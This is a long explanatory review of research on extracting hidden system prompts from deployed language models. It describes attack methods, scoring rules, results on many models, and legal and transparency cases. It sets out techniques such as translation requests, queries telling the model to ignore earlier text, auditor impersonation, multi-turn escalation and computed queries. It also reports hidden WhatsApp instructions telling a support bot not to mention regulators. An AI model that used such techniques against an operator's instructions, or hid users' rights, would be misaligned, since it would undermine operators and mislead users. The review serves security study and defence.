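# Extracting Hidden System Prompts from Deployed Language Models

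## What is a hidden system prompt, and what counts as extracting it?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message in the text a product sends to a large language model. It gives the model a role (such as a support assistant for an airline), rules to follow and, in many products, a description of the tools it can use. Users normally don't see it. Prompt extraction, or prompt leaking, means recovering that hidden text by sending queries to the product and reading its answers.

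### How the prompt reaches the model

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

$$f_p(q) = \mathrm{LM}(p, q)$$

Here $p$ is the system prompt, $q$ is the user's query, LM is the language model and $f_p$ is the product as the user sees it. The user supplies $q$, the product adds $p$ on every call, and the user gets back the model's output. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same step as concatenation, in which the application joins the two strings and sends the result to the model.

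The model therefore receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token from everything that came before, appends it, and repeats. The developer's instructions must be in this sequence for the model to follow them, even if they don't appear on the user's screen. So a model that can quote or translate a passage the user pasted in can do the same with the developer's instructions.

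Hui and colleagues express the chance of a word-for-word leak as a product of probabilities. Call the prompt's tokens $e_1, \dots, e_n$, and let $a$ be an attack query, meaning a user message that someone has written or computed to make the model reveal its prompt. Then

$$\Pr(p \mid p \oplus a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(e_i \mid p \oplus a,\, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1})$$

where $\oplus$ stands for joining two strings. Long products like this shrink quickly. If each token of a 50-token prompt comes back with probability 0.99, the whole prompt comes back intact only about 60% of the time. In practice the first few tokens matter most, since a model that has already produced the opening of a text tends to carry on with it.

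Some models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-chat, use special markers to separate the system prompt from the user's message, though both remain in the text the model reads. In principle, the markers give the model enough information to treat the two differently, but Zhang and colleagues found that these models still leaked their prompts.

In both studies, the attacker has black-box access, meaning they can send queries and read answers but cannot see the model's weights or internal states. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker is limited to around 100 queries, cannot see token probabilities, and is using a service that resets between queries. The attacker uses the answers to produce a guess, $g$, at the real prompt, either by combining several answers or by picking the best one.

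### Extraction, injection and jailbreaking

Extraction overlaps with prompt injection and jailbreaking, and people often use the three terms loosely. Prompt injection means overriding the developer's instructions with one's own. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its rules forbid. Extraction aims only to obtain the text of the prompt. Hui and colleagues point out that extraction is stricter than jailbreaking in one respect, because it has to reproduce particular words, while a jailbreak succeeds with any wording that carries the forbidden content. They got poor results when they adapted existing jailbreaking methods to extraction.

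Extraction overlaps with prompt injection because attackers can use injection to extract a prompt. Many system prompts tell the model to keep the prompt secret, and an attacker who gets past that instruction has used injection. Earlier injection attacks inspired the queries that Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand.

The research goes back to 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro tested whether handwritten queries could make GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, reveal its instructions. The practice became famous the next year with Microsoft's Bing Chat. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* recounts that users exposed instructions in which Microsoft told the bot to keep its internal alias, "Sydney", secret. Zhang and colleagues raise the problem that people who post such finds rarely have the real prompt to compare them against.

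### Why developers hide their prompts

The most common reason given in the research is money. Many products run on a model that anyone can rent or download, so their prompts are largely what sets them apart. Zhang and colleagues call the prompt the "secret sauce" and argue that someone who has it can essentially replicate the product's behaviour. People even buy and sell prompts on marketplaces such as PromptBase.

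Poe, a platform that hosts applications by many developers, lets each developer choose whether to keep the prompt confidential. Hui and colleagues found that developers kept it confidential for 3,945 of 7,165 applications (55%).

Developers also hide prompts for security. A prompt often states what the model must refuse and under what conditions, and an attacker who has read these rules knows which ones to work around. Some prompts would also embarrass the company that wrote them. Developers rarely give this reason publicly, but several of the cases below suggest they have reason to worry.

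### Why some developers publish them

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude chatbot and has committed to logging changes to them, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit. The published prompts do not apply to the interface that outside developers use to access Claude. xAI began publishing the prompts for its Grok chatbot in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorized change led Grok to post unprompted about "white genocide" on the social network X. xAI's page on the code-hosting site GitHub lists a public repository of prompts for the Grok assistant and the Grok bot on X. As of November 2025, the institute found no such transparency for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

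Even the companies that publish their system prompts have published them only in part. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in September 2026 that crucial portions of Claude's prompt remained unpublished. In a conversation he quotes, Claude listed blocks of text that follow the core prompt when the matching feature is on, including notes on memory, guidelines for web search and citations, and rules for ending a conversation. This list is the model's description of its input, so it needs the same checking as any other extracted text.

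xAI had a worse gap in July 2025. The company blamed a run of antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a line in its system prompt, and Willison could not find that line in the history of prompts xAI had published. Willison's diagnosis was that xAI updated the repository by hand, and that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

People still extract system prompts from companies that publish them. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares versions of Claude's prompt to learn about Anthropic's product decisions, using a copy from a public GitHub collection of leaked prompts.

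A discovery in October 2026 gave WhatsApp users a more practical reason to care about hidden instructions than curiosity about product design. Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting social-media content in bulk, read all 545 pages that WhatsApp's help centre links to. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reports that 80 of them contained a total of 102 blocks of text that were addressed to an AI and never showed on screen. Most of the text was harmless. Cornelißen (2026), in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, cites a note explaining that refunds for a paid version of WhatsApp go through the app store.

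Two blocks were different. One concerned users who could not delete their account because they had lost their phone or number, and told the AI not to recommend contacting a data protection authority or any other regulator. The other told the AI not to cite privacy laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, once a user had mentioned a lawyer or a lawsuit, even if the user brought those laws up. WhatsApp tells users in its own privacy policy for Europe that they can complain to a regulator, and names the law that gives them that right.

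WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot, that a bug had put them in the pages, and that it did not want the chatbot to offer legal advice. The company had removed all 102 blocks by 18 October.

The instructions were in the source code that WhatsApp's servers sent to every visitor's browser, so nobody had to query the chatbot to get them, and this was not prompt extraction. That makes them better evidence than most leaked prompts. Saltman has a product to sell, but anyone can compare the Internet Archive's copies of the account-deletion page, which include the hidden text on 9 October but not on 18 October. The page source doesn't show how closely the chatbot followed the instructions.

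### Is a system prompt a trade secret?

The owner of a commercially valuable prompt might expect the law to protect it. OpenEvidence, which offers an AI tool for medical professionals, sought that protection in February 2025 by suing a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get past the platform's restrictions on non-medical use. Pathway had then allegedly run dozens of "prompt injection" attacks to learn how the system worked, which would count as attempted extraction as defined above.

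OpenEvidence called the system prompt "a proprietary and extremely valuable asset" in its complaint, as quoted in JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. Pathway replied in a June 2025 motion to dismiss that sending queries through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

*Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) explains the legal test on which the dispute depends. US law does not protect information that others can readily ascertain by proper means, and it requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. If research shows that a few plain questions recover most prompts, a defendant can argue that the prompt was readily ascertainable, and perhaps that the owner of a product that answers such questions did not take reasonable measures to protect it. The owner's best reply is probably to challenge how the defendant gained access. Asking a chatbot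 a question may be proper, but using a false medical identity to reach the chatbot is harder to defend.

The Pathway case never tested either argument. Doximity, a health-technology company that OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence then dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 but kept the right to refile the claims and planned to pursue them against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity settled a year later, as Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. Gershenson and Pope consider the trade-secret questions raised by the Pathway case unanswered.

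Chinese authorities have treated prompts as part of a trade secret, though in a much easier case. China's State Administration for Market Regulation publicised the case in August 2026. Sun, a senior algorithm expert, had signed a confidentiality agreement but sent an employer's prompt templates, review rules and annotation specifications directly to a company that Sun controlled. The authorities treated the combination as a trade secret, separate from any source code, and fined Sun 350,000 yuan, according to China IP Law Update's *China's SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected*. The case offers little guidance on what happens when the product itself outputs the text to a stranger who asks for it.

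### How researchers score an extraction

To establish that an attack worked, a researcher needs the real prompt and a rule for comparing the guess with it. Outsiders seldom have the real prompt of a commercial product, so most experiments use prompts that the researchers chose themselves. But Zhang and colleagues could check an extraction from Claude 3 because a version of its prompt was already public.

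The comparison rules differ between the two founding studies, and the same words mean different things in each. Zhang and colleagues count an *exact match* when every sentence of the prompt appears somewhere in the guess:

$$\text{exact-match}(p, g) = \mathbb{1}\left[\forall \text{ sentence } s \text{ of } p : s \text{ is a substring of } g\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They check sentence by sentence because models often add a cheerful opening line or turn the text into a numbered list, and neither change hides the prompt from a human reader. In Hui and colleagues' PLeak study, *exact match* requires the whole reconstruction to equal the prompt, while *substring match* allows extra text before or after it.

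Even the Zhang version of exact match fails on a changed capital letter or a stray space. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an *approximate match*, which uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$\text{approx-match}(p, g) = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(\mathrm{tokens}(p), \mathrm{tokens}(g))|}{|\mathrm{tokens}(p)|} \geq 90\%\right]$$

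Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens and a guess contains 46 of them in the right order. The ratio is 46/50, or 92%, so the guess passes, since the cutoff for a prompt of this length is 45 tokens. It fails exact match under either definition because at least one sentence is missing a token.

Here is how four guesses at that prompt would fare:

| Guess | Zhang and colleagues: exact | Zhang and colleagues: approximate | Hui and colleagues: exact | Hui and colleagues: substring |
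|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, word for word | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, after an added opening line | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Every sentence intact, but with a number before each | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 46 of 50 tokens, in order | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The choice of score can greatly change the measured success rate. On a set of 153 role-setting prompts, Zhang and colleagues' attack on the smallest Llama-2-chat model succeeded 14.4% of the time by exact match and 76.5% by approximate match. Neither score is right for every purpose. Most of the approximate matches would be good enough for someone who wants to copy a product. But a guess that misses four of a prompt's 50 tokens can still pass, and those four could include the "not" in a safety rule, which would reverse the rule's meaning. The approximate score also divides only by the length of the prompt,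 so it doesn't penalize a guess that surrounds the right text with invented material.

Hui and colleagues also report *semantic similarity*, which measures how close both texts are in meaning by comparing numerical representations of them. A paraphrase can score well on this measure even if it fails on every score in the table, but a high value does not establish that the recovered wording is genuine.

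## How did the two founding studies recover prompts, and how often?

Zhang and colleagues sent models plain requests in English, while Hui and colleagues, in the PLeak study, used a computer to search for queries that work. Both attacks recovered most of the prompts they were tested on, but the success rates are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested, such as GPT-4, Llama-2-chat and Claude 3. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* record the launch of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

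### Asking in 105 ways

Zhang and colleagues wrote five attack queries by hand. Most ask the model to repeat earlier text, and some borrow from prompt injection by telling it to ignore what came before. They then had GPT-4 write 100 variations, so an attack on one prompt takes 105 queries. Attacking GPT-4 was more expensive, so they used only the 15 queries that had worked best during development. No query depends on the answer to an earlier one, so the attack needs no skill or improvisation once the list exists.

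The attack can succeed even if most of these queries fail. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a later experiment that reused the 105 queries on a model with an undefended system prompt. When that prompt told the model to talk like a pirate, an average of 15.5 of the 105 answers were exact matches by Zhang and colleagues' definition, and 27.25 were approximate matches. A randomly chosen answer would therefore have had the wrong text about three times in four.

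The attacker needs a way to identify accurate extractions without seeing the real prompt. Zhang and colleagues checked whether repeated extractions agreed, because a model tends to produce more consistent text when it is copying its prompt than when it is making one up. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model suited to scoring text, to compare each extraction with the others and estimate what share of the real prompt's tokens it contains. They used 16,000 training examples built from prompts they had set aside for development.

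Call the extractions $e_1, \dots, e_k$ and DeBERTa's estimate $f$. The confidence in extraction $e_i$ is

$$P(e_i) = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{m=1}^{8} f\big(e_i;\ \pi_m(E_i)\big)$$

where $E_i$ stands for all the other extractions and $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_8$ are eight random orderings of them. The averaging is there because DeBERTa's estimate can shift with the order in which it reads the texts. The attack's final guess is the extraction with the highest $P$.

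The attacker also learns how far to trust the guess. When $P$ was at least 90%, the guess was an approximate match more than 90% of the time on every model except Alpaca-7B, where the figure was 80%. This matters more for a real attack than the raw success rate, since a competitor who recovers nine prompts out of ten still needs to know which one is invented. However, the estimator measures agreement between answers, so it could assign a high $P$ to a false prompt if the model made up the same one every time.

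### Results on 11 models

The test prompts came from three sources. Unnatural Instructions is a collection of short task descriptions that a language model wrote from human examples. ShareGPT is a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers treated the first message of each conversation as the secret prompt. The third source is a public list of 153 prompts that assign the model a role, such as food critic. Only the role prompts look much like the system prompts of real products. None of the prompts came with a defense, such as an instruction to keep the text secret.

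Here are the percentages of prompts recovered from six of the models. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of Meta's early LLaMA models that other groups trained to follow instructions. A name ending in 7B means the model has about 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Unnatural Instructions (approximate) | ShareGPT (approximate) | Role prompts (approximate) | Average (approximate) | Average (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
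| Alpaca-7B | 53.6 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 67.9 | 48.7 |
| Vicuna 1.3-33B | 97.8 | 85.4 | 97.4 | 93.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 99.4 | 85.2 | 76.5 | 87.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 99.8 | 91.8 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 59.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.8 | 85.6 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4 | 76.2 | 87.6 | 94.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 |

Of all 11 models, Llama-2-chat-70B had the highest average approximate match and Alpaca-7B had the lowest. About two thirds of the prompts were recovered even from Alpaca-7B.

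GPT-4's weakest result, 76.2% on Unnatural Instructions, may have little to do with resistance. Zhang and colleagues show four randomly chosen GPT-4 guesses from that set, and only one failed. The prompt in that case told the model to read a text and identify the speaker, and GPT-4 replied that it had received no text to analyze. It seems to have treated the attack query as a failed attempt to use the product. One example can't establish how common this was, and GPT-4 was also tested with only 15 queries, compared with 105 for other models.

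Some guesses near the 90% cutoff changed what the prompt meant. One prompt included an instruction to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. The guess had "greater than 0.5" instead, which gives the wrong label at exactly 0.5, but it still scored 90.9%. Another guess added an instruction to write a program.

There is only weak evidence that more capable models leak more, though they might be expected to because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between a model's extraction rate and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. With only 11 models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The pattern is clearer within the Llama-2-chat family, where average approximate match rises from 87.0% to 92.3% to 95.2% as the models get larger. But GPT-4 leaked slightly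 less than the weaker GPT-3.5.

Two other possible protections, randomness and prompt length, made little difference. Many products add randomness when they choose each token, which could disrupt word-for-word copying. When the researchers added it on three models, success rates fell by at most 11.8 percentage points, and in two cases they rose slightly. Longer prompts were barely harder to extract than short ones (a correlation of −0.07). The length result doesn't extend far, because the researchers left out ShareGPT conversations of more than 256 tokens, and many products now use prompts of several thousand.

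### Bing Chat, Claude 3 and other live products

Live products had defenses that the laboratory prompts lacked. Microsoft's prompt for Bing Chat told the model to refuse to discuss its instructions, and a direct request in English failed. Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to translate its instructions into another language, then translated the answer back into English. This worked in Japanese, Finnish and other languages. The Finnish answer described two tools, for web search and image generation, and rules on tone, formatting and copyrighted material, as well as the rule against discussing the instructions.

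The researchers think Bing Chat probably had an output filter that blocked answers containing text from the system prompt. A filter looking for English sentences would miss the same sentences in Japanese. This explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the model refused more reliably in English than in other languages, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is correct.

Translated prompts can't be compared word for word, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the extractions agreed in content across languages. ChatGPT's answers in German, Korean, Portuguese and Chinese all gave the same few facts, including a knowledge cutoff of January 2022 and the date of the conversation. The researchers also counted the extractions from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, as consistent, but these are less convincing. The German version offers help with current events, while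 the Spanish and French versions have a line about following instructions thoughtfully that the German one lacks. Some of this text could be a self-description the model learned in training rather than part of a prompt.

Claude 3 Sonnet allowed a better check because Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, posted the Claude 3 system prompt on X in March 2024. The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* reproduces it. Zhang and colleagues' extractions are dated 13 March, about a week after the post. They closely match the published text, but in every language they lack three sentences, on widely held views, stereotypes and controversial topics, and include an extra one telling Claude that it can't open links.

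Either an inaccurate extraction or a change to the prompt would explain these differences. Zhang and colleagues suspected a change, since a model inventing text would be unlikely to invent the same sentence in Spanish, French and Portuguese. They were right about the extra sentence. Willison quotes Anthropic's Alex Albert as saying the company added it in mid-March.

The three missing sentences are harder to explain. Anthropic began officially publishing its prompts in August 2024, and the first batch covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*. The Haiku prompt in Anthropic's *System prompts* lacks the same three sentences. Its instruction on discussing events after the model's cutoff also has distinctive wording, which appears in the extractions but not in Askell's version. Anthropic didn't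 publish that wording until five months after the extractions. Most likely, Sonnet was running a prompt close to Haiku's, and the extractions were more accurate than the public text the researchers had to check them against.

### PLeak's computed queries

Hui and colleagues searched for attack queries instead of writing them by hand. The attacker runs a language model, called the shadow model, on their own computer and collects shadow prompts that stand in for the unknown target prompt. Because the attacker knows these prompts and can see the shadow model's probabilities, they can measure how close any candidate query comes to causing a leak, even if the model's visible answer is useless.

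The measure is a loss, a number that the search tries to make as small as possible. For a shadow prompt $p$ with tokens $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and an attack query $a$, it is the average negative log-probability of the prompt's tokens:

$$\ell(p, a) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(e_i \mid p \oplus a,\, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1})$$

A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to repeat the prompt. Small reductions in loss can greatly raise the chance of a complete leak, which is $e^{-n\ell}$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens and a loss of $\ell$. For a 50-token prompt, cutting the loss from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that chance from 0.7% to 61%. The search adds up the loss over all the shadow prompts, which favors a query that works on prompts in general over one that suits only a single prompt.

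The search changes the query's tokens and keeps the changes that lower the loss. The resulting query only has to make the model more likely to repeat the text before it, so it doesn't have to make sense to a person.

Hui and colleagues first search for a query that makes the model produce only the first few tokens of each shadow prompt. They then extend the target by some more tokens and continue from the query they already have, repeating this until the target is the entire prompt. Aiming for the whole prompt from the start works badly because a random query has almost no chance of producing the full text, which leaves the search with little to guide it. Starting with the opening tokens also makes sense because they matter most to a leak.

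The attacker then sends several finished queries to the real product, which requires only black-box access. Each answer may contain the prompt plus extra text, such as a polite opening before it or rambling after it. The extra text tends to vary between answers while the prompt stays the same, so PLeak keeps only the text that the answers share. Zhang and colleagues also rely on agreement between answers, but they use it to choose one answer, which they leave unedited.

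In offline tests on applications the researchers built from open models, PLeak's exact-match score averaged 0.823, meaning it reproduced about 82% of the prompts with nothing added or missing. Zhang and colleagues' queries averaged roughly 0.08 in the same tests.

An attacker often won't know which model a product uses, or won't have a copy of it to run. PLeak is then useful only if a query computed on one model also works on another. Hui and colleagues tested this transfer between open models and, in a more demanding test, on 50 real applications on Poe, where many developers leave their prompts visible, so recovered prompts can be checked against the originals. PLeak recovered 34 of the 50 prompts exactly (68%), and Zhang and colleagues' queries recovered 10 (20%). With a sample this small, PLeak's true success rate on applications like these could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-50s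 to the high 70s in percentage terms, but the gap between the two attacks is much too wide to be luck.

### Why the same queries scored 86% and 20%

Zhang and colleagues' queries recovered 86.0% of GPT-4's prompts in their own study and 20% of the Poe prompts in Hui and colleagues' study. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure includes approximate matches, while Hui and colleagues' figure counts only exact matches, which rules out a guess with even one added word.

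Of the four random GPT-4 guesses in Zhang and colleagues' study, three would tell any reader what the prompt was. All three pass approximate match, and two also pass the study's own version of exact match. None of the four would pass exact match as Hui and colleagues define it, because even these three add an opening line, numbering or both. The three would also fail the more forgiving substring match, because numbering breaks up the text in two of them and the third changes a few words.

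The studies' different ways of combining answers widened the gap. Hui and colleagues scored the rival attacks on their best single answer, which gave those attacks some help, since a real attacker would have to work out which answer was best. But Hui and colleagues' own attack could first remove whatever the answers didn't share, which helps a great deal under a score that penalizes every extra word. Zhang and colleagues' queries were scored without this step. Hui and colleagues also worked from the July 2023 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, not the final one.

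The two studies also tested different models. Hui and colleagues' offline tests included GPT-J and OPT, older models that were not trained to follow instructions. Asking such a model to repeat its prompt works poorly, and Zhang and colleagues left the original LLaMA out of their results for much the same reason. PLeak has an advantage on these models because it searches for any input that makes the model more likely to output its prompt, whether or not that input reads as a request. The lack of instruction training may explain why the handwritten queries averaged only about 0.23 offline, even on substring match.

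The prompts also differed. Zhang and colleagues used task descriptions, opening chat messages and role prompts, whereas developers wrote the Poe prompts for applications that people were using. Neither study reran the other's attack with the other's prompts, models and score, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

PLeak beat the handwritten queries on the same applications under the same rule, and that result holds for anyone who needs the exact text. For a developer worried about a competitor reading the prompt, the 20% is better treated as a minimum, because it excludes answers that revealed the prompt in a slightly different format.

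## Do the attacks work on newer systems, and is the recovered text genuine?

Simple requests still extract hidden text from most models on the market, but the newest models from the largest companies have mostly resisted the broadest test so far. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) ran that test for *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, using 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. They fixed the list of models on 6 October 2026.

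In one test, each model had a random 16-character code in its system prompt and was told never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a human, then tried to extract the code. Only an answer containing the exact code counted as a leak. A leaked code must be genuine, because there are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes, too many for a model to guess the right one.

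The agent got the code from 296 models and failed with 50. It couldn't test the other 17, for reasons such as the model no longer responding or only producing audio. The agent first asked for a French translation of the instructions, a request similar to one that worked on Bing Chat in 2023, and 116 models revealed the code in response.

The 50 models that did not leak include Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, all the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models on the list, Gemini 3.6 to 3.8 Flash, and Grok 4.6 and 4.7. Slightly older models from the same families, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5, all leaked. Near the end of the campaign, the agent and its operator ran about 2,700 conversations with the hardest targets and recovered one more code.

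This is decent evidence that the newest models are harder to attack, but Serpa and colleagues stress that a failed attack doesn't prove a model is safe. A stronger attacker might have succeeded. The test also covers only a secret code that the model was told to guard, and a model could keep that code while reciting ordinary instructions it wasn't told to hide. Claude Fable 5.1 kept its code, yet Breunig analyzed a copy of its system prompt from a public collection of leaks.

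### An agent that learns what to ask

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an attack that runs without human guidance. JustAsk, released in January and revised in June, gives a coding agent 28 kinds of request. Half fit in a single message, such as asking for a translation or claiming to be an auditor. The others take several messages, for instance starting with a harmless question and working up to a request for the system prompt. The list is fixed, and the agent learns which requests work on a given target.

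It picks the kind of request $s$ with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCB}(s) = \bar r_s + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

where $\bar r_s$ is the success rate of that kind of request so far, $n_s$ is how often the agent has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of attempts. The second term is a bonus for requests the agent has rarely tried. Suppose one kind has worked in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 1 of 2. Their scores are about 1.3 and 2.1, so the agent tries the second one again, even though its success rate is lower.

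The agent had little to learn from most targets, since 33 of the 41 models in the main test responded to a single request to reflect on their own guidelines. The other 8 needed a longer conversation. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, an agent that asked plainly reached a similarity of 0.80 to the real text. JustAsk scored lower with three attempts (0.76) and higher with ten (0.89).

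Older handwritten queries also did well. Zheng and colleagues compared JustAsk with Raccoon, a 2024 benchmark of such queries, by hiding a known 1,168-token prompt in four models and allowing three attempts on each. Raccoon scored 0.95 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.94 on Gemini Flash, while JustAsk scored 0.75 and 0.81. The two were almost level on Claude Sonnet 4, and JustAsk was slightly ahead (0.73 to 0.70) on GPT-4o, the most resistant of the four.

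### What "100% success" means

Zheng and colleagues report that JustAsk succeeded on all 41 models, but they had no real prompt to check most of the results against. They counted an extraction as a success if the model's answers agreed with one another. They measured agreement by averaging two semantic similarities, one between answers to the same kind of request and one between answers to different kinds, and required an average of at least 0.7.

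They chose that cutoff after looking at the scores. A cutoff of 0.8 would have given a success rate of 73%, and 0.85 would have given 46%. Generic text can also pass the cutoff easily. Their own example compares two answers from an imaginary model. Both describe an assistant that tries to be helpful, safe and honest and refuses harmful requests, and they score 0.89.

The records are also inconsistent. The full results list both similarities for every model, but according to the caption, the researchers recorded the first for only 2 models and the second for 32. Both scores require more than one answer, yet MiniMax M2.1 has both even though its log shows a single attempt and no further validation. I would put little weight on the 100% figure until someone explains these entries.

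The researchers' own grading is more informative. They classed 2% of the extractions as verbatim, 29% as strong paraphrases with specific rules, and 68% as weak paraphrases that gave a basic identity and generic guidelines. Those percentages work out to 1, 12 and 28 models, and the one verbatim extraction came from Grok.

### Did the models have a hidden prompt at all?

A developer who calls a model through an API normally supplies the system prompt. If the developer leaves it out, there may be nothing to extract, unless the model's provider adds text. Anthropic's published prompts, for example, don't apply to its API. A model with no prompt can still describe its principles when asked, because it learned a self-description in training. Many of the 28 weak extractions could be such self-descriptions.

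Two of the hardest cases support this reading. Claude Opus 4.5 described its identity and principles but denied that they came from a verbatim document, and the attempt still counted as a success. GPT-5.2-codex resisted until the agent, after 11 messages, got it to fill in a template presented as fictional. Zheng and colleagues treat the completed template as reflecting the real prompt's structure, but they had no real prompt to compare it with.

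Zheng and colleagues class 23 of the 41 models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. A researcher could easily check whether the recovered text is genuine by running one of these models with an empty system prompt and asking the same questions. If the same "prompt" came back, it would have come from training. Zheng and colleagues report no such test.

The evidence is much better for products that certainly have a prompt. Here are the cases where the researchers could compare an extraction with the original:

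| Target | Source of the real prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's file-exploring subagent | Decompiled software package | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI's public repository | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI | Open source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | Open source code | 0.67 |

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are coding tools that run on the user's computer. The Claude Code extraction included the rule that the subagent must not create, change or delete files. This rule matches the decompiled text, so JustAsk can recover the substance of a real prompt, though the Codex result shows that it doesn't always.

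Agreement between answers may not be a reliable sign that an extraction is genuine. In controlled tests, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the consistency score and similarity to the real prompt. But both numbers settled as the conversations went on, and two quantities that follow the same path over time correlate strongly even if neither reliably predicts the other. The controlled prompts described for their defense experiments also came from JustAsk's earlier extractions. If the correlation was measured on the same prompts, a model could score well by repeating its usual self-description without using the prompt.

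The strongest evidence against relying on consistency is that 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one, whatever kind of request the agent used. An answer can therefore be consistent and false, probably because these models trained on text written by other companies' models. StepFun's Step3 passed the consistency check with a score of 0.77, even though it named DeepSeek in response to three kinds of request, OpenAI in response to another, and StepFun in response to a fifth.

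Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's confidence estimator has the same weakness, and Zheng and colleagues concede that their own score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

### Rebuilding a prompt from ordinary answers

An attacker can also infer the prompt without asking for it. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) send four questions that a new user might ask, such as what the product is good for, so a filter that looks for suspicious requests would not catch them. Each question requests 16 short items, which gives 64 pieces of text. A second model, trained for this task, then writes the prompt most likely to have produced them.

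The attack is called output2prompt. For system prompts, its second model was trained on 25,000 examples that GPT-3.5 wrote from the names and descriptions of real applications. The model reads each of the 64 pieces separately, which cuts the peak memory for this step to about one sixty-fourth. Training took about four hours on one graphics card.

In a test on short, hidden user prompts given to Llama-2-chat, the reconstructions averaged 96.7 out of 100 in similarity to the originals, but only 21% were exact copies. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov argue that similarity is the better measure, since someone cloning an application needs a prompt that does the same job. But the similarity scale is lenient, since the adversarial queries they used for comparison averaged 85.8 without producing any exact copies.

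JustAsk's results include a weak competing method labeled "Zhang et al." The reference list shows that this is output2prompt, whose lead author is Collin Zhang. The 105 handwritten queries come from a different paper, by Yiming Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, so output2prompt's scores of 0.36 to 0.67 on the 1,168-token prompt are not evidence that those queries have stopped working.

*PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs even less material. Prompt marketplaces often show buyers a sample input and output, and one such pair can be enough. A language model first guesses the prompt from the pair. The attack has learned from public prompts of the same type, such as prompts for advertising copy, how guesses tend to differ from the original in style, logic and structure. It uses these differences to improve the guess, then removes words that belong only to the sample input. Otherwise, a prompt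 stolen from a shoe advertisement might only work for shoes.

In the version Yang and colleagues published in August 2025, PRSA succeeded against 46.1% of marketplace prompts, compared with 17.8% for earlier methods, at no more than 12.3% of the original prompt's price. In application stores, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 39% for earlier methods. Success means reproducing what the prompt does. The attack also revealed a previously unknown Easter egg in "Math", a popular application in OpenAI's GPT Store.

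Yang and colleagues found that the risk of leakage rises with the mutual information between a prompt and its output, a measure of how much the output narrows down what the prompt could be. This suggests that these attacks can't recover a rule that never affects the answers an attacker sees, or the name of a tool that runs out of the attacker's sight.

### Longer prompts and hidden outputs

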